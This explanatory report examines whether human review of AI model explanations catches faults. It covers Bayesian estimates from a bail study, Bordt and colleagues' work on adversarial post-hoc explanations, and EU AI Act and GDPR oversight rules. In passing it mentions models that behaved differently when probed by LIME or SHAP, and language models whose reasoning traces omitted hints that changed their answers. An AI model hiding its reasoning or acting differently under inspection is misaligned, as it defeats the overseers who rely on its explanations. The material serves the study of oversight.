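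### The four premises of the safeguard

A bank or court that relies on people to review explanations is assuming four things:

1. The reviewer receives an explanation of the model.
2. If the model has a serious fault, the explanation shows it.
3. If the explanation shows a fault, the reviewer notices it.
4. A reviewer who notices a fault can do something effective about it.

Review fails if any one of these four premises fails. If each holds in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones hold, review would stop only about 41% of bad models (0.8⁴). The table sorts the evidence from earlier sections by the premise it weakens.

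| Premise | Evidence that weakens it |
|---|---|
| The reviewer receives an explanation | Leading AI companies show users what seems to be a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. |
| The explanation shows the fault | The bail explanation left out race. Altered models got clean LIME and SHAP scores. Language models' reasoning traces left out hints that had changed the answer. |
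| The reviewer notices | Four of 11 data scientists noticed a planted error in a chart. Heat maps that pointed to irrelevant parts of an X-ray barely helped clinicians reject a biased model's predictions. |
| The reviewer can act | People who learned about a loan model's hidden gender bias made decisions that were hardly fairer. People who overrode an AI after seeing gendered words were no more accurate in those overrides. |

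An explanation that leaves out the fault does the most damage, because no later step can make up for the omission. The law students could reject the bail model, and most would have done so if the explanation had listed race. The aids in the previous section mostly help people notice a fault that an explanation already shows. Reading an advanced language model's reasoning for signs of misconduct has the same weakness, since it can reveal only what the model writes down.

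Once a court has installed a model, a judge can only overrule it one defendant at a time, and so has less power than someone deciding whether to deploy it.

### What is an approval worth?

To illustrate with partly invented numbers, suppose suppliers submit 1,000 models, 200 of which are biased. Reviewers approve 90% of the 800 sound models. The approval rates for the biased models come from the bail study: 10% when the explanation named race and gender, and 88% when it hid them.

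Let b be the share of submitted models that are biased, r the approval rate for biased models and s the approval rate for sound ones. The chance that an approved model is biased is

$$P(\text{biased}\mid\text{approved})=\frac{b\,r}{b\,r+(1-b)\,s}$$

| | Explanations name the prohibited feature | Explanations hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound models approved | 720 of 800 | 720 of 800 |
| Biased models approved | 20 of 200 | 176 of 200 |
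| Share of approved models that are biased | 2.7% | 19.6% |
| Share of rejected models that are biased | 69% | 23% |

Before any review, a model has a 20% chance of being biased. If explanations name the prohibited feature, that chance falls to 2.7% for an approved model. If they hide it, the chance is 19.6% for an approved model and 23% for a rejected one, so the public learns very little from the reviewers' decision.

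Adding reviewers doesn't solve this. Suppose three people judge each model independently and all three must approve it. The chance that an approved model is biased falls to about 0.03% when the explanations name the feature, but is still 18.9% when they hide it, because all three people see the same misleading rules.

This result depends on the assumption that reviewers approve 90% of sound models. Lakkaraju and Bastani didn't test a sound model, so nobody knows how often their students would have approved one. If reviewers approved only 60% of sound models, 26.8% of the models approved with misleading explanations would be biased, and approval would be a reason to suspect a model more. That could happen if dishonest suppliers tailor their explanations to what reviewers want and honest suppliers don't.

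The borrowed rates are also uncertain because each comes from about ten students. Their 95% confidence intervals extend up to 45% for the explanation that named race and gender, and 52% for the one that hid them. At those upper limits, the chance of bias after approval would be nearly the same, at 11.1% and 12.6%. Both rates are unlikely to be that far off at once.

Some real suppliers would probably hide bias and others would not. If one in ten biased models came with an explanation that hid the bias, 4.7% of approved models would be biased, and if half did, 12% would be. Reviewers can't tell how common such explanations are, so an approval is informative only if the party under review does not control the explanation, or if few suppliers use that control to hide faults.

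### When the supplier and the reviewer want different things

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion from law, philosophy and computer science. It covers explanations of single decisions, such as LIME scores, SHAP scores and counterfactuals.

Explanations can be given in cooperative settings, where everyone wants the model to work well, or adversarial ones, where interests conflict. A team fixing its own model is in a cooperative setting. A bank that has refused a loan is in an adversarial one if the customer wants to contest the refusal as discriminatory. The customer may use the explanation against the bank, so the bank has an incentive to give one that is hard to contest.

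Human experts often earn trust by explaining themselves. Bordt and colleagues point out that this works because people deal with each other repeatedly, so an expert who gives false reasons risks losing trust later. Some hope that algorithms can earn trust in the same way, but a bank that explains one refusal to one customer may never need that customer's trust again.

The bank also has plenty of room to choose, without stating anything false. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision, only different ways to summarise how the inputs relate to the output. Their experiments on standard datasets show how much the choices matter:

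- **The method.** They applied four attribution methods to one person's income prediction from one model. SHAP gave a large score to the person's age, while another method gave the largest score to capital gains.
- **The counterfactual.** In a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.
- **The model.** Two models agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes patients, but their SHAP scores could differ even for a patient about whom they agreed. A company could choose between equally accurate models according to which one produces more convenient explanations.
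- **The comparison data.** SHAP compares a person with a reference group. In a small constructed example, changing that group moved almost all of the score from one feature to the other.

In one experiment, researchers trained a breast cancer classifier on real labels, reaching 96% accuracy, and another of the same type on random labels. They found the two classifiers' SHAP scores hard to tell apart, which suggests that some explanations reveal little.

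The earlier court example shows the effect of one such choice. The model labels everyone in group A risky, and 98% of the people in neighbourhood N belong to group A. For a member of group A who lives in N, the model's output is 1. The average output is 0.5, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 between group and address.

One version of SHAP uses the real correlation between the two features. Learning the person's address alone raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.98, and learning the group alone raises it to 1. Averaging over both orders gives

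$$\phi_{\text{group}}=\tfrac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-0.98)\big]=0.26,\qquad \phi_{\text{address}}=\tfrac12\big[(0.98-0.5)+(1-1)\big]=0.24$$

Another version ignores the correlation and fills in the unknown feature with values drawn at random from all the records. Knowing the address then doesn't change the expected output, so group gets 0.5 and address gets 0. Researchers use both versions. A company that wanted its model to look as if it relied partly on neighbourhood could pick the first version and cite published work in support.

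Bordt and colleagues argue that a regulator can check a company's explanations only if it can submit cases to the model, and that with this access it can look for discrimination directly, using data of its own choosing, so the explanations add nothing. Access to the source code and training data would also let the regulator rule out a rigged explanation method, but it wouldn't show which of several reasonable methods was correct. The researchers conclude that explanations of this kind are "either trivial or harmful" when interests conflict.

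### How well does the argument hold up?

Bordt and colleagues' argument is strongest on incentives. Their experiments are weaker evidence that a supplier could hide a blatant bias, because they mainly show that reasonable explanation methods disagree. In the court example, switching versions of SHAP halves the score for group but doesn't remove it. Bordt and colleagues also don't report how many of the 100 or more counterfactuals for each person would have concealed the use of a sensitive feature. Other work provides better evidence of concealment, such as the model that behaved differently when LIME or SHAP probed it.

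An explanation is a statement by the company, and a regulator who can query the model can test it. The claim that explanations become useless once a regulator has this access therefore also goes a little too far. For example, the published bail explanation lists missed court dates as a factor. A regulator with access to the model could change that entry for any defendant and find that the label never changes. The company would then have to account for a false statement, which may be easier to prove than unlawful discrimination. Bordt and colleagues accept that a regulator can test explanations for consistency with the model, but they don't consider using an inconsistency as evidence against the company. This use requires access to the model, which ordinary customers don't have.

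Human review can fail even when people share interests and have no motive to hide a fault, because reviewers still have to notice it. The data scientists who overlooked planted errors had no reason to deceive themselves, and the loan reviewers who missed a gender bias were looking at an accurate chart.

Defenders of review can reply that many faults come from carelessness, and the bail study suggests that review can catch such faults. When the rule-learning method was free to use any feature, it included race and gender, and only one student in ten approved the model. A supplier who ran that method without editing its candidate rules could easily expose its own bias. Explanations also help developers look for faults. LIME, for example, revealed that a text classifier relied on words like "Posting". Bordt and colleagues agree that explanations are useful for debugging and scientific discovery.

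The strength of this reply depends on what share of biased models come from careless suppliers, which none of these studies measured. Routine review could also change that share. A supplier who knows that reviewers reject any explanation that mentions race might fix the model, or might just leave race out of the explanation.

Bordt and colleagues suggest that a society unwilling to leave a company any discretion over a decision should forbid black-box models for it and require models that people can read. The bail study gives this some support, since only 9.1% of students approved the model after reading its actual rules, but the rules were few and the bias was obvious. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that they knew of no research on readable models in adversarial settings. A company could build a readable model that uses a proxy, and its rules would be accurate but still look harmless.

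Human review can also come after other checks. Popoola and Sheppard propose a six-step audit that starts with automated measurements and ends with people judging whether they can interpret the explanations. That way, people don't have to discover bias from the explanations alone.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR, both impose duties relevant to human review. When the AI Act was still a draft, Bordt and colleagues complained that neither law made clear how much explanation it required. The AI Act became law in 2024, and the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the GDPR's explanation requirement in 2025.

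| Provision | What it requires | When it applies | Must someone check the explanation against the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People harmed by certain decisions can ask for an explanation | From 2 August 2026, but with doubtful effect before December 2027 | No |
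| GDPR, Article 15 | People can ask about the logic of certain automated decisions | Already | Not routinely, though a court or authority may examine it in a dispute |

#### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14, as adopted in 2024, covers most of the four premises. The people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output, taking into account the available interpretation tools, and to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system.

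Relying on human oversight assumes that a serious fault would show in what the overseer sees, but Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require anyone to test whether the interpretation tools describe the system accurately. Other articles require suppliers to examine their training data for bias and to test the system itself, so the Act doesn't depend on explanations alone. But among the listed high-risk uses, outside assessors are currently relevant only to biometric systems, according to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the Act. The supplier of a credit-scoring model would normally assess its own compliance.

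The Omnibus also postponed Article 14, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. So a public authority in the EU could use an older risk model for almost three years after the rules start before the model has to meet Article 14.

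#### Explanations for the people affected

Article 86 gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that rely on AI systems in most of the listed high-risk uses, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Omnibus did not postpone this article, but the right depends on the system counting as high-risk. The rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone could successfully rely on Article 86 before then.

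Even then, the article requires only that the explanation be clear and meaningful, and an explanation built from proxies could seem both. A court might well decide that a false explanation isn't meaningful, but someone would first have to discover that it was false.

The GDPR comes closer to requiring accuracy. Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

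The requirement to explain what was "actually applied" would rule out an explanation like the one in the bail study, since the model didn't use missed court dates. But the Court also indicated that it could be enough to tell a person how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, so a company could choose one that mentions income and leaves out gender, as the bank did in the earlier example. It is unclear whether that would satisfy the duty to explain the principles actually applied.

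Under the ruling, a company that argues the information would reveal trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. An outsider may therefore examine the real procedure, but only after somebody has complained and the company has objected, so the ruling doesn't create a routine check of explanations against models.

#### Powers to look at the model itself

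Authorities have better tools for checking explanations than customers do. The European Union's Omnibus lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor, order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them. The Office can also appoint independent auditors and fine companies that give it incorrect or misleading information. These powers mainly cover systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose AI model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities, which would normally supervise a bank's credit model, can inspect documentation and data and, in limited circumstances, source code. Authorities can choose whether to use these powers, and they don't have to examine every model.

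Comparing a model's outcomes across groups can require sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, whose use the law restricts. Before the Omnibus, the AI Act let suppliers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with safeguards. The Omnibus extends this permission to the organisations that use high-risk systems, and to suppliers and users of other AI systems.

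The AI Act does less for reviewers' ability to notice faults. It originally required companies to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now only requires them to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

### The "humanwashing" critique

Wilson, Swana and colleagues argue in *Humanwashing* (2026) that the phrase "human in the loop" often creates a false sense of safety. They compare humanwashing to greenwashing, in which a company makes its products sound better for the environment than they are. Humanwashing makes an AI system look as good as possible by mentioning human involvement without disclosing what the person does.

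Part of their objection to the phrase "human in the loop" is that decision systems usually have no loop. A robot's operator receives sensor data and sends instructions back to the machine, but a loan decision doesn't normally travel back to the sources of the information behind it. The phrase also blurs the difference between keeping someone informed and giving them control. A reviewer who reads explanations is informed, but the model won't necessarily change if the reviewer objects.

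Wilson and colleagues draw on Ben Green's 2022 article about government algorithms, which criticises the untested assumption that people can oversee such systems effectively. Green warns that oversight policies can let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. For example, a court that deployed the biased bail model could say its judges review every recommendation, and blame the judges for bad decisions.

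The critique also cites a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, with gains in tasks that involved creating something. Combinations did worse when the AI was better than the people, and better when it wasn't. Beating the better of the two is a demanding standard, since a doctor with AI can do better than a doctor without it and still do worse than the AI alone. The review shows that a human reviewer doesn't automatically improve a good model, but it is weaker evidence of how well a reviewer can stop a bad one.

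The GDPR's special protections apply to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid them by adding a human reviewer who approves whatever the model recommends. Britain's data protection regulator says human input must be meaningful, but Wilson and colleagues note that academic papers, suppliers' marketing and deployed systems rarely make clear how to achieve this.

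*Humanwashing* is an argument about language with no new experiment, and it discusses oversight in general, not misleading explanations. It still suggests useful questions: who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any real effect. If a court says its judges review a bail model's explanations, asking what they can see needs to include asking who produced the explanations and whether anyone independent compared them with the model.
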